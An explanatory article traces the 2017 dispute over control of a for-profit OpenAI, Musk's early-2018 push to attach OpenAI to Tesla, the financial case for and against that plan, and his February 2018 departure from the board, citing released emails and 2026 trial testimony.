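# Musk's 2018 proposal to fold OpenAI into Tesla and his departure from its board

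## OpenAI, Musk and Tesla before January 2018

OpenAI, the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Elon Musk, who ran the electric carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, co-founded it and became co-chair of its board. At the end of January 2018, Musk told the other founders that the laboratory was bound to fail against Google, and a day later he argued that only Tesla gave it any hope. They rejected the idea, and on February 20, 2018, OpenAI announced that he was leaving the board. The episode later became evidence in *Musk v. Altman*, the federal lawsuit Musk filed against OpenAI and its leaders in August 2024, which went to trial in the spring of 2026. By January 2018, the idea of moving OpenAI's work to Tesla was about three months old. It came out of a dispute among the founders over money and control that began in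 the summer of 2017.

### A laboratory to rival Google

Musk negotiated OpenAI's future with Sam Altman, who then led the startup incubator Y Combinator; Greg Brockman, a software engineer; and Ilya Sutskever, a machine-learning researcher who had come from Google. The four worried that Google would be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Altman raised this with Musk on May 25, 2015, in the message that opens *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, an online compilation of the released correspondence. He wrote that humanity would almost certainly develop AI anyway, so it seemed good for "someone other than Google to do it first".

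Musk thought of the new organisation as the opposite of DeepMind, the London laboratory under Demis Hassabis that Google already owned. His first suggestion for a name was "Freemind", according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), a running list of the trial exhibits. Musk testified that Larry Page, Google's co-founder, had called him a "specieist" in 2015 for favouring humans over digital life, and that OpenAI exists because of that remark (Fortune, 2026). The 2015 emails show that Musk and Altman both wanted a counterweight to Google.

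The founders set up OpenAI as a nonprofit, a charity with no owners whose assets must serve its stated purpose. Its founding papers ruled out organising it "for the private gain of any person", according to the court's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), reproduced on the legal site FindLaw. Musk and Altman became co-chairs, and Musk was one of the largest donors from the start.

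Musk wavered on whether OpenAI should be a nonprofit, and his doubts predated its money problem. In November 2015 he proposed an "independent, pure play 501c3", the tax-code term for a charity, but the same month he wrote that an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better. In December 2016 he told associates at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that DeepMind was moving very fast and that the nonprofit form might have been a mistake because it lacked urgency.

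### The price of computing

In 2017 OpenAI was training a program to play the video game Dota 2, and its researchers found that they needed far more computing power than they had planned for. Sutskever explained why in emails that OpenAI (2024) published in a December 2024 post titled *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. He wrote on June 12, 2017 that a large cluster of machines used to let a laboratory run more experiments at once but not bigger ones, so a university could keep up with Google. Engineers had since learned to use hundreds of GPUs, the graphics chips that train neural networks, in a single experiment. That experiment could be a hundred times larger than one machine could run in a similar time. The smallest cluster that could compete, he wrote, had therefore grown by a factor of 10 to 100.

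A month later, on July 12, Sutskever worked out how much hardware this would require. He argued that breakthroughs had historically come from models that took seven to ten days to train, because researchers lose track of slower experiments, and that the available hardware therefore limited what anyone could discover. OpenAI had 600 GPUs and needed 5,000 as soon as possible. He estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's research groups, had about 100,000.

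OpenAI could afford the first step. Sutskever estimated that it would take no more than $12 million for equipment and $5–6 million in running costs over the next year, and OpenAI's tax return for 2017 lists about $33 million in revenue, most of it gifts. But hardware spending would have to grow exponentially every year. Sutskever offered the reassurance that AGI could "ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware", but $10 billion was about 300 times the charity's 2017 income. He called funding the biggest thing outside the founders' direct control.

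### The talks about a for-profit

On July 13 Brockman and Musk discussed a merger with Cerebras, a chip startup, and the conversation turned to OpenAI's structure. That evening Brockman told Shivon Zilis that Musk thought the nonprofit had been right early on but might not be anymore. Brockman added that he and Sutskever agreed. Zilis carried messages between Musk and the others throughout this period. She had advised OpenAI since 2016 and also worked for Musk at Tesla and Neuralink. She joined OpenAI's board in 2020 and is the mother of four of Musk's children. On August 11 OpenAI's program beat the best human players at the one-on-one version of Dota 2, and that night Musk wrote to the others that this was "the triggering event."

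The plan was a for-profit affiliate, a company tied to the nonprofit that could sell shares to investors. The founders usually called it a "B corp", their loose name for a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter. Musk wanted three things from it:

- **Equity.** Zilis told Brockman on September 4 that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about holding 50 to 60 percent. An ownership table from the same month gave Musk 51.20 percent and the other three founders 11.01 percent each. Jared Birchall, who managed Musk's money, described it to him as the table that Sutskever and Brockman were proposing, so by then they had at least put a Musk majority on paper.
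- **Board seats.** Sutskever suggested three seats for Musk and one for each of the others. Musk answered on September 13 that he should appoint four, which would outvote the other three. He would "unequivocally have initial control", he wrote, though he expected this to change quickly as the board grew to 12 or 16 members. On a board of 16 he counted his own influence at 25 percent.
- **The post of CEO.** Musk told Brockman and Sutskever that he needed the title so that everyone would know who was in charge, although he also said that he hated the job.

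Birchall registered the new company on September 15, on Musk's instructions.

At the trial the two sides disagreed about how long Musk's control would have lasted. Musk compared the arrangement to Tesla, where he once held a majority and now holds around 15 percent. OpenAI answered that nothing guaranteed he would ever give up his board majority, Barbara Ortutay reported for the Associated Press. *Elon Musk Had 'Hair-Raising' Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids* (2026) reports Altman's testimony about a "hair-raising moment" when Musk suggested that control should pass to his children if he died. Musk's email of September 13 supports his account of his intentions, but it was a forecast, and he offered no date or mechanism that would have forced him to step back.

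Brockman and Sutskever came to the same conclusion on September 20, 2017, writing to Musk and Altman that the structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", regardless of his current intentions. They argued that OpenAI existed partly to prevent an AGI dictatorship under Hassabis, so it made no sense to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. They presented this as a worry they had been afraid to raise, but Musk had heard a version of it in August, when Zilis reported that the two wanted an ironclad guarantee that no one person would have absolute control. He had replied that they should go and start a company.

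The same email contained a smaller objection that became important later. Musk seemed to want to buy Cerebras through Tesla, and Brockman and Sutskever pointed out that Tesla's duty to maximize shareholder returns did not match OpenAI's mission. They also asked Altman why he, too, cared so much about being CEO.

Musk ended the talks the same day. "Guys, I've had enough," he wrote. He said they could either do something on their own or continue OpenAI as a nonprofit, and that he would stop funding it until they firmly committed to staying. In a second message he added that his earlier terms were no longer on offer. Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit. (OpenAI's copy of the reply is timestamped the same minute as Musk's messages, but the court dates it to the following day.) Musk set the nonprofit condition only after the for-profit talks had broken down over his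 control, a sequence that matters for the later lawsuit.

### Karpathy's move to Tesla

In early 2017, well before the September quarrel, Musk asked OpenAI to send people to help with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. The four who went were Brockman, Sutskever, Scott Gray and Andrej Karpathy, a computer-vision researcher on OpenAI's founding team. Brockman testified that they did not feel free to refuse, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (2026), The Verge's live report from the courtroom. In June 2017 Karpathy left to become Tesla's director of computer vision. Seven months later he wrote the email that Musk used to argue for attaching OpenAI to Tesla.

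Whether Musk recruited Karpathy is disputed. OpenAI maintains that he did in its January 2026 post *The truth Elon left out*. Brockman told the jury that Musk had come to him with "an apology and a confession", saying he had made Karpathy an offer and Karpathy had accepted. Musk denied asking Karpathy to leave. According to The Verge's live report, he testified that he hired Karpathy only after hearing that Karpathy was leaving anyway.

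The best evidence is an email Musk wrote in June 2017. He ranked Karpathy second in the world in computer vision, after Sutskever, and predicted that the "OpenAI guys are gonna want to kill me", but he thought the hire was necessary. AIChief, a site that published trial coverage, also reports the exchange that followed in court. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt asked whether an OpenAI board member should have urged Karpathy to stay, and Musk answered that people should have a right to work where they want.

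The email shows that Musk made the hire knowing OpenAI would resent it, but not who spoke first, so Musk's version could still be true. The order of those conversations hardly matters to the question of his place on the board, because he owed duties to both OpenAI and Tesla and acted for Tesla when both wanted the same researcher. This was a conflict of interest in the ordinary sense, eight months before OpenAI used that phrase to explain his departure. In October 2017 he also told a Neuralink co-founder that he had no problem with pitching jobs to OpenAI's people.

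### The Tesla plans of autumn 2017

After the talks collapsed, Musk first tried to get Brockman and Sutskever to commit to the nonprofit. By OpenAI's account, Zilis told them in early October that he wanted two more board seats, a promise not to quit for some time and an agreement not to recruit OpenAI's staff. They never accepted these terms. A few weeks later Musk called the for-profit's failure a happy accident, saying it could never have raised enough money, and began to press for a merger with Tesla. The Tesla idea therefore dates from late October or the first days of November. It began no later than November 6, when, according to Brockman's notes, he and Sutskever were weighing Tesla against the nonprofit and preferred the nonprofit.

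OpenAI says that Musk's offer came with an immediate budget of a billion dollars, which would then grow exponentially. That sum is many times OpenAI's income for 2017 and would have answered Sutskever's July email almost completely. OpenAI's December 2024 timeline lists the offer under January 2018, but OpenAI also writes that the offer followed the breakdown of negotiations, and that the team, not wanting to work at Tesla, spent "the next months" looking for other money. That sequence fits an offer in autumn 2017 better. OpenAI published no message containing the billion-dollar figure, so the figure depends on OpenAI's own account.

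Evidence from Musk's side shows that he was also considering an AI laboratory within Tesla. In late 2017 Zilis sketched an event at which Tesla would announce "a world-leading AI lab (?)" to rival DeepMind and Facebook's researchers, according to the Financial Times' *Elon Musk tried to recruit Sam Altman for role at Tesla* (2026). The question mark is hers and suggests that the plan for a laboratory was not yet firm. By early 2018 she had listed nine possible routes to AGI, most of which centred on Tesla. One was to hire Altman to run AI there, and another was to poach Hassabis for the same job.

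Zilis testified that a Tesla board seat for Altman, a further inducement, was "on the table" around late 2017, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Weighed Offering Altman Tesla Board Seat, Jury Told* (2026). Sam Teller, Musk's chief of staff, texted Altman that Musk "remains very open to you joining the Tesla board as part of this" and would build a stronger AI team at Tesla however the conversations about OpenAI ended. Altman told the jury in May 2026 that he had seen "a vague, like a lightweight threat in there" that Tesla would go ahead with or without OpenAI. The Verge's live report quotes the text without a date. Another account of the testimony places the attempt to start a Tesla AI unit in 2018, but the mention of the board seat makes the end of 2017 a more likely date for the text.

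Altman was a defendant when he described the message, which was more than eight years old, and Teller's wording is polite. But Altman did not invent this reading later, since Brockman was already worrying on November 6, 2017 about what would happen if Musk started a competitor.

None of this had yet caused an open split. On New Year's Day 2018, Sutskever wrote to thank Musk for pushing OpenAI to build custom hardware and called him the "most overwhelmingly competent person in the world". Brockman sent a similar note.

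### How the documents became public

Almost every document quoted above reached the public through someone with a stake in the lawsuits. OpenAI released the first of them in a post on March 5, 2024, days after Musk had sued it in a California state court, before the later federal case. *Musk wanted control over OpenAI, emails released by the company allege* (Anchorage Daily News, 2024) describes the post as OpenAI's first public reply to the state suit. OpenAI wanted to show that Musk had sought control and a merger with Tesla, and, as Fortune (2024) noted, that he had agreed in 2016 to a less open OpenAI.

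The second release, on December 13, 2024, was longer and had a narrower purpose. Musk was asking the federal court to stop OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company, and Engadget's *OpenAI published more of Elon Musk's emails* (2024) explains that OpenAI published the 2017 negotiations to show that he had once wanted such a conversion himself. OpenAI blacked out parts of the emails and linked them with its own commentary. The emails are good evidence, but the billion-dollar budget comes from the commentary, which is one party's recollection.

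Musk's lawyers obtained Brockman's private notes through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over documents. They quoted from the notes to argue that the other founders had misled Musk about staying a nonprofit. They also quoted Musk as insisting in September 2017 that OpenAI remain an "essentially philanthropic endeavor". OpenAI responded on January 16, 2026 with longer extracts. These reverse much of the point of Musk's quote, because they show him asking how to move from a nonprofit to something philanthropic that was also a "B-corp or C-corp or something".

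The court's summary judgment order also needs care, because at that stage a judge must read the evidence in favour of the party resisting the motion, who was Musk on the claims against OpenAI. The order also describes Musk proposing during the 2017 talks that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla "as its cash cow", but that phrase is Karpathy's, from January 2018.

The trial in April and May 2026 revealed the most, because both sides entered exhibits and could question each other's witnesses. Zilis's evidence on the Tesla plans is the clearest example. Before she appeared, Fortune reported that Musk's lawyers meant to use her to support his account of the early years. After she testified, Savitt told reporters that she had helped OpenAI by showing that Musk would accept a for-profit as long as he controlled it.

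## The proposal of January and February 2018

At the start of 2018 OpenAI was still a nonprofit, and its leaders were looking for a way to pay for hardware. One option was an initial coin offering (ICO), a public sale of digital tokens, which Zilis later described as an instrument "to purchase compute in advance". On January 21 Altman told Musk that members of OpenAI's safety team had many concerns about it and that he wanted to ask the whole staff. Musk agreed. Ten days later Musk rejected the ICO, and over the next fourteen hours he narrowed his list of ways to save OpenAI from two to one.

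### The emails of January 31 and February 1

The exchange began early in the afternoon of January 31, when Karpathy, by then at Tesla, sent Musk a chart of how many papers each institution had submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Google had 83, while Berkeley, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and MIT had 20 to 30 each. Karpathy called the count an imperfect measure because some companies care less about publishing.

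Forty-two minutes later Musk wrote to Brockman, Sutskever and Altman that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". He said he would not support an ICO because it would destroy OpenAI's credibility. The only paths he could think of were a major expansion of OpenAI, a major expansion of Tesla's AI work, or perhaps both. Expanding OpenAI would require far more donations and highly credible new board members. He added that he would either become much more involved or largely withdraw. OpenAI's December 2024 timeline summarizes this as a warning that OpenAI would fail "unless we merged into Tesla", but Musk set no such condition that afternoon.

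Brockman replied at 10:56 that night. He agreed that OpenAI had to change course, but he thought the best future would come from "a major expansion of OpenAI". He reported some appetite for donations among the people he and Sutskever had met, and a "very large appetite" for investments. Altman was working on a way to raise money without a public offering. Over three years OpenAI would build custom chips, a massive data centre and the best software team in the field. Its staff would grow from about 40 at the beginning of 2017 to 100 at the end of 2018, 300 a year later and 900 at the end of 2020. (In March 2019 OpenAI counted around 100 employees, so it roughly met the first target.)

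Brockman called the "moral high ground" OpenAI's biggest tool. To keep it, he said, OpenAI should try its best to remain a nonprofit, put more effort into safety and give governments unbiased advice. Being a nonprofit had some practical value. When Musk asked Nvidia's chief executive in 2016 for an early unit of a scarce supercomputer, he stressed that OpenAI was a nonprofit unaffiliated with Tesla, and he got one, according to exhibits listed by The Verge. But "try our best" was also a hedge. In November 2017 Brockman had written privately that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", according to the court order on FindLaw.

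Karpathy sent a longer email at 11:54 p.m., 58 minutes after Brockman's. Musk had asked him that afternoon what he thought made sense. Karpathy recommended that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow", and added that he had mentioned the idea before. Musk forwarded the message to Brockman and Sutskever before four in the morning, without copying Altman. He wrote that Karpathy was "exactly right" and that Tesla was the only path that could hope to "hold a candle to Google". Even then, he thought the chance of becoming a counterweight to Google was small, though he wrote that it "just isn't zero".

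Later accounts made it unclear who said what. When OpenAI first released the email in March 2024, it redacted Karpathy's name and a passage on DeepMind's costs, so readers could not tell that the email came from a Tesla employee with an interest in the company's plans. A text copy that sdan (2024) posted on the code-sharing site GitHub preserves the redactions. In its counterclaims against Musk, OpenAI (2025) attributed the proposal to him and wrote that a "for-profit pivot" would let OpenAI use Tesla as its cash cow. Karpathy had treated the for-profit pivot and the use of Tesla as a cash cow as separate options, and preferred the second.

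Musk turned to Tesla only after the founders' negotiations over a for-profit affiliate had failed. The January 2026 court order places the "cash cow" proposal among the 2017 talks, which makes the Tesla plan look like Musk's alternative to the affiliate while the founders were still negotiating it.

### Karpathy's argument

The email is the only detailed case for the Tesla proposal that either side has released. It runs roughly as follows:

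1. Computing power, data and infrastructure drive progress in AI, and computing power may even be sufficient for AGI.
2. Anyone can quickly copy a published idea. An underfunded laboratory that publishes its research may therefore help Google for free.
3. OpenAI was "burning cash", and its funding model could not reach the scale needed to compete with Google.
4. A for-profit OpenAI would probably attract a lot of investment, but building a product from scratch would take years and distract from research, and investors might push it in the wrong directions.
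5. Attaching OpenAI to another large company, such as Apple or Amazon, would fail because of "incompatible company DNA".
6. OpenAI's researchers could help Tesla reach full self-driving in about two to three years. Tesla would then sell many more cars and trucks, and the proceeds could pay for AI research.

He concluded that nothing else could reach "sustainable Google-scale capital within a decade".

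The founders already agreed on the first premise. Sutskever had told Musk in February 2016 that large clusters of machines helped but mattered less than powerful ideas, but by July 2017 he saw hardware as the limit on discovery. Later events supported that view. According to figures in OpenAI's counterclaims, GPT-3, its 2020 language model, needed over 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1, released in mid-2018. But Karpathy overstated the case when he wrote that the core algorithms had remained largely unchanged since the 1990s, because both models used the transformer, a network design that Google researchers had published in June 2017.

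The transformer also complicates the second premise. Karpathy worried that Google would copy OpenAI, but here OpenAI, the smaller laboratory, copied Google and gained more from open publication than Google did. His point about scale still holds, because OpenAI needed enough machines to exploit the idea.

Karpathy was right about donations. He put DeepMind's 2016 operating expenses at around $250 million, excluding computing, and guessed that they had since risen to about $500 million a year. The OpenAI nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else over its whole existence, according to the March 2024 post by OpenAI (2024). Together, those donations would have covered little more than half of DeepMind's 2016 operating expenses. In September 2017, Brockman and Sutskever had believed that a determined effort could raise hundreds of millions in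 donations, but even that would have covered DeepMind's expenses for only about a year.

Karpathy was partly right about the for-profit route. OpenAI at first attracted investors without building a product. When it announced its for-profit arm in March 2019, it planned to concentrate on technology and work out later how to make money. The products it eventually sold, including ChatGPT, came directly out of its research on language models, so the choice between research and a product was less stark than Karpathy thought. His worry about investors was better founded, as the terms of Microsoft's investment later showed.

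He gave no evidence for the fifth premise beyond the phrase about company DNA. He did not mention Microsoft, which had been selling OpenAI discounted computing since 2016 in return for being named as a sponsor.

### Whether Tesla could have paid

Karpathy described Google as an $800 billion company and put the 2016 net income of its parent, Alphabet, at about $20 billion. Tesla was worth about $60 billion at the end of January 2018, and its annual report for 2017 shows a net loss of nearly $2 billion. Its operations used about $61 million in cash that year, and it spent another $3.4 billion on factories and equipment, for a total of roughly $3.5 billion. It ended the year with $3.4 billion in cash.

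Given those figures, the immediate billion-dollar budget that OpenAI says Musk offered looks very ambitious. It would have equalled nearly three quarters of what Tesla spent on research and development in 2017, and almost a third of its cash. Tesla could have borrowed or sold shares to cover it, but it was already doing both to build the Model 3, its first mass-market car.

Karpathy answered that Tesla would grow. He wrote that self-driving could raise its market value to "high O(~100K)" and that Tesla could "use that revenue to fund the AI work". The notation means "of the order of 100,000", probably in millions of dollars. That is $100 billion, and "high" suggests several hundred billion. However, he mistakenly referred to market value as revenue. Market value is the total price of a company's shares, while revenue is what customers pay the company in a year. A rise in the share price makes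 shareholders richer but does not by itself bring the company any money.

The argument can be fixed, because a company with a high share price can raise money by selling new shares while giving up only a small part of its ownership. Tesla's market value passed $100 billion in January 2020 and reached about $670 billion by the end of that year, and Tesla raised about $12.3 billion from share offerings in 2020, according to its annual report. That is more than the $10 billion in hardware that Sutskever had thought sufficient for AGI. Karpathy's forecast of Tesla's value therefore came true within three years, and by then Tesla could have financed a very large laboratory.

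But self-driving did not produce that rise. Investors valued Tesla for its electric cars and for the prospect of self-driving long before the technology worked. Karpathy's two to three years ended in January 2021, when Tesla was testing a system that still needed an attentive driver. Tesla began carrying paying passengers in a small area of Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the front passenger seat, and Musk announced the first rides there without one in January 2026.

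A laboratory inside Tesla would also have competed with the factories for money until the share sales of 2020. In November 2018 Musk told Gabe Newell, co-founder of the games company Valve, that Tesla had cash flow "on the order of billions of dollars per year" to build AI hardware. Tesla's operations brought in about $2.1 billion that year, far more than in 2017, but the company spent almost exactly that much on plant and equipment.

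### Microsoft as the alternative

Musk grew more pessimistic about OpenAI over the year. On December 17, 2018, Altman told him that OpenAI was working on a deal to move its computing from Google to Microsoft, and that it should have enough money for about two years. Nine days later, Musk put the probability of OpenAI being relevant to DeepMind and Google at "0%. Not 1%", unless its execution and resources changed dramatically. He wrote that several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". He compared OpenAI to Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, which he considered hopelessly behind SpaceX.

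Altman asked to meet to discuss how to raise the percentage. He thought OpenAI had a good plan and a path to the capital but was not moving fast enough. He added that "none of us want to be Bezos here!" Musk was unmoved and told him to always overestimate competitors.

In its March 2024 post, OpenAI places Musk's estimate of a zero chance of success around the time of his departure and omits the condition he attached to it. The condition matters because OpenAI's resources did change. In July 2019, about eighteen months after Karpathy's email, Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion. It added $2 billion in March 2021 and $10 billion in January 2023. Karpathy had looked a decade ahead for an alternative to Tesla, and one had clearly appeared within five years.

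The first billion was well short of the "billions per year" Musk had said OpenAI needed, but OpenAI still built GPT-3 in the period that followed. Musk had overestimated how much it needed at once, though he and Karpathy were closer to right about what it would need over a longer period. Altman eventually said much the same, writing to Musk in October 2020 that there was "no way we can hold a candle to DeepMind without many billions of dollars". He thought Microsoft was the best way to get them "with the least compromise".

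But OpenAI compromised to get Microsoft's first investment. It gave Microsoft rights to as much as $20 billion of its profits and made Microsoft its exclusive supplier of cloud computing. Microsoft also got an exclusive licence to commercialise one model for a year, during which OpenAI could not release that model as open source. This is fairly close to the pressure from investors that Karpathy had predicted. OpenAI nonetheless kept its own board, and Microsoft did not employ its researchers or choose its chief executive.

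The strongest argument for the Tesla proposal is therefore that OpenAI needed the backing of a very rich company and could not remain a laboratory funded by gifts. Karpathy and Musk were wrong that only Tesla could fill that role. Parekh (2026) writes in *AI*, a newsletter post on Musk's companies, that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have the strongest public AI models in late 2026 and that OpenAI is preparing to sell shares to the public in 2027.

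Musk founded his own rival to Google, xAI, in 2023 as a separate company rather than inside Tesla, and it later became part of SpaceX. Dow (2026) reported in *Tesla and SpaceX take first step towards merger, would dilute all shareholders* that the boards of the two companies formed committees in October 2026 to explore a merger. If the companies merge, Tesla will be in the same company as a large AI laboratory, almost nine years after Musk proposed combining it with OpenAI.

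### Why the other founders refused

OpenAI's published emails include no reply to the email Musk forwarded on February 1. Brockman had suggested talking that afternoon, so the refusal may have been oral. Techzine, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Zilis testified that Musk wanted OpenAI to become a Tesla subsidiary and that Altman, Brockman and Sutskever turned him down.

Their clearest objection was Tesla's duty to its shareholders, which Brockman and Sutskever had raised in September 2017. Altman made the same point at the trial, according to Geo News (2026). "Fundamentally, Tesla needs to serve its customers and sell cars," he testified, and he doubted that OpenAI could have made sure its mission was acted on. American courts give directors wide discretion over how to spend a company's money, so Tesla's board could have defended a research budget as a long-term investment. It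 would have had more trouble defending a decision to give away a profitable technology or to stop work on a dangerous one, either of which OpenAI's mission might have required.

The other main reason for the refusal was control. Altman told the jury that the founders had started OpenAI partly because they did not think any one person should control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are", as Fortune (2026) reported. In its counterclaims, OpenAI gives this as the ground for the refusal and describes Tesla as a company that Musk controlled. Musk could answer that he held only about a fifth of Tesla's shares, far short of the majority he had sought in OpenAI, and that Tesla's other shareholders could outvote him. The Tesla proposal gave him less formal power than the 2017 plan, but as Tesla's chief executive he would have directed the laboratory from day to day, and the other founders would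 have lost the board seats that the earlier plan gave them.

OpenAI also says its team did not want to work at Tesla. It has published no messages from staff to support this, but the claim is plausible. Such reluctance would have weakened the plan, because OpenAI owned little hardware and published much of its research, so Tesla would mainly have been acquiring people, who were free to leave.

Musk's argument depended on his forecast that OpenAI was certain to fail against Google without Tesla. In that case, its independence protected nobody, and a small chance inside Tesla was better than none. He was candid about how small he thought that chance was. The argument is reasonable if one accepts the forecast, but Brockman had offered a different one that same night, with investors already interested, and Musk's forwarded email did not address it.

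### A B corp inside Tesla

In February 2018 Zilis suggested making OpenAI a B corp subsidiary of Tesla to soften the objections. The subsidiary's directors would have had to weigh its public purpose against Tesla's financial interest, and Tesla could have funded OpenAI without putting the researchers directly under the car business. Many structures were being considered at the time, she testified, and most of her nine routes to AGI also involved Tesla.

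The weakness is that if Tesla had owned all the shares, only Tesla could have enforced the purpose. Under the law of Delaware, where Birchall had registered the 2017 company, only shareholders can sue a public benefit corporation's directors for neglecting its public purpose. Tesla could also have replaced the directors or voted to remove the purpose from the charter. The founders could have reduced the problem by leaving the nonprofit with a large stake or a veto, but that would have reopened the negotiation over control.

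Any version of the plan also had to comply with charity law. A nonprofit can sell its assets at a fair price and spend the proceeds on its purpose, but it cannot give those assets to a company's shareholders. In the January 2026 order, the court held that a donor may sue to enforce the purpose of a charitable gift. By that reasoning, OpenAI's other donors, who together gave more than twice as much as Musk, could have sued its directors, including Musk, over a transfer to Tesla. A jury rejected Musk's own suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but that case concerned OpenAI's own for-profit business. The nonprofit kept formal control of that business when the business was formed in 2019, whereas it would have given up control under the Tesla proposal.

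The founders did not discuss these limits in the emails of January 31 and February 1, and the limits would not necessarily have stopped them. Tesla could have hired the researchers one by one, paid a fair price for any software it needed and left the charity in place with the money.

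## The departure of February 20, 2018, and the money

In an email on January 31, hours before he settled on Tesla as OpenAI's only hope, Musk described how he might leave OpenAI. He complained about how the other founders had managed things and called the board situation "very weak". He wrote that unless they fixed the problems, his engagement would "drop to near zero" and he would "publicly reduce" his association, because he did not want people to overestimate his influence or the time he gave. He did not mention a conflict with Tesla, which was the only reason OpenAI gave for his departure three weeks later.

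### The announcement

On February 20, OpenAI (2018) published a short post titled "OpenAI supporters", mostly about money. OpenAI welcomed new donors, including Gabe Newell, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the Olympic athletes Ashton Eaton and Brianne Theisen-Eaton. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, one of OpenAI's original backers, was "significantly increasing his contribution".

Two sentences about Musk followed. He would leave the board but "continue to donate and advise the organization", and because Tesla was becoming more focused on AI, his leaving would "eliminate a potential future conflict". Four directors remained: Brockman, Sutskever, Altman and Holden Karnofsky, who ran the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. (In an October 2025 court filing, OpenAI (2025) gave February 21 as the day the resignation took effect.)

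The press took the explanation at face value. In *Elon Musk Is Leaving the Board of an AI Safety Group*, Huddleston (2018) told Fortune's readers that Musk wanted to avoid conflicts with Tesla's work on autonomous driving. OpenAI had not mentioned driving, but it was a natural guess because Tesla made cars. Readers would have imagined two organisations that needed some of the same engineers, and had no reason to think Musk was considering a rival AGI laboratory.

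OpenAI left out of its announcement the failed talks about a for-profit, the Tesla proposal and Musk's forecast of certain failure. It also left out that his quarterly grants had stopped months earlier, which made its statement that he would "continue to donate" misleading. As a charity appealing for donations, OpenAI had an obvious reason not to publicise a quarrel with its most famous donor. The other founders had doubts about Musk too. According to the Financial Times, Zilis told Teller in a February 2018 email that they thought Musk an "incredible human being" who "really hasn't done his homework" on AI, and that this worried them about working with him.

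OpenAI also promised a "next phase" of spending on people and computing power, without mentioning a business. In March 2018, Altman sent Microsoft plans for a "new commercial venture" in hardware and services for training AI, according to the court order on FindLaw. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wondered whether "the big OpenAI donors" knew about them.

### The farewell meeting

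Musk spoke to OpenAI's staff on the day of the announcement. According to OpenAI's December 2024 account, he told them to pursue the path they saw to raising billions of dollars a year, and said he would do advanced AI research at Tesla, which he believed was the only organization that could get that much money. In its March 2024 post, OpenAI described his plan as "an AGI competitor within Tesla".

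Joshua Achiam, a safety researcher who had joined the permanent staff two months earlier, attended the meeting and testified about it in May 2026. He remembered 50 or 60 people being there, almost the whole staff, according to Local News Matters. Altman asked Musk a few questions and then let the employees ask theirs. Achiam recalled Musk giving two reasons for leaving. Tesla was about to accelerate its AI work and would recruit engineers who might otherwise choose OpenAI, which created a conflict. Musk was also unhappy with OpenAI's progress against DeepMind and wanted to move faster on his own.

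Several members of the safety staff asked what would happen if Musk started a race to AGI. Achiam told Musk that such a race was an "unsafe proposition", and Musk called him a "jackass", according to Achiam. Musk had earlier denied calling anyone that but allowed that he might have said "don't be a jackass", Lopatto and Field (2026) reported from the courtroom for The Verge. At the next staff meeting, Achiam's colleagues gave him a trophy inscribed "Never stop being a jackass for safety". Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, was one of the two who presented it, according to 爱范儿's *那个当面把马斯克怼到破防的刺头，也离开 OpenAI 了* (2026), a Chinese profile of Achiam.

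The trophy supports Achiam's memory of the insult, but the subject of the argument matters more. The safety researchers had little reason to ask about a race unless Musk had told them he meant to pursue AGI himself, so their questions support OpenAI's claim that he announced a plan for AI research at Tesla.

Achiam still worked for OpenAI when he testified, and he acknowledged that his shares had been worth more than $10 million. But part of his testimony matches an earlier account, Semafor's *The secret history of Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and OpenAI*, which appeared in 2023, before Musk sued, and drew on eight people who knew the story. They said the speech was mainly about the conflict of interest, and that most employees "didn't entirely buy the story".

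In 2018, OpenAI mentioned only the conflict of interest. In its 2024 accounts of the meeting, it mentioned only the money and the Tesla plan, which better suited its case against Musk. Achiam's recollection is the most complete because it includes both.

Some staff were glad to see Musk go. Altman told the jury that the departure raised morale among employees who disliked Musk's "hardcore" approach, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). As a defendant, Altman had reason to play down the loss, but Achiam's trophy suggests that at least some of his colleagues did welcome the departure.

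### Whether the conflict was only potential

A charity's directors must put its interests first when they act on its behalf, and Musk's hiring of Karpathy for Tesla in June 2017 had already raised the question of whether he had met that duty. *Court Texts Show Musk Tried To Fold OpenAI Into Tesla* (2026), a report by the financial newsletter Briefs, says Zilis conceded on the stand that Musk had approached Karpathy first. If that is right, it undermines Musk's testimony that Karpathy was leaving anyway.

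As he left, Musk planned to hire more people from OpenAI. In February 2018, Zilis texted him that the "trust game is about to get tricky" and asked whether to stay "close and friendly to OpenAI to keep info flowing" or start to distance herself. Luciano-Adams (2026) quotes his answer in *Musk Companion, Former OpenAI Board Member Shivon Zilis Testifies in OpenAI Trial*. He told her to stay close, but said he would "actively try to remove three or four people" from OpenAI and bring them to Tesla. He expected others to follow over time without being actively recruited. On the day he resigned, Zilis suggested that he might be able to get Sutskever.

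Fortune (2026) brings up the "close and friendly" question just after it mentions Musk founding xAI in 2023, which could suggest that Zilis asked it then. Luciano-Adams dates the question to Musk's resignation, which fits much better.

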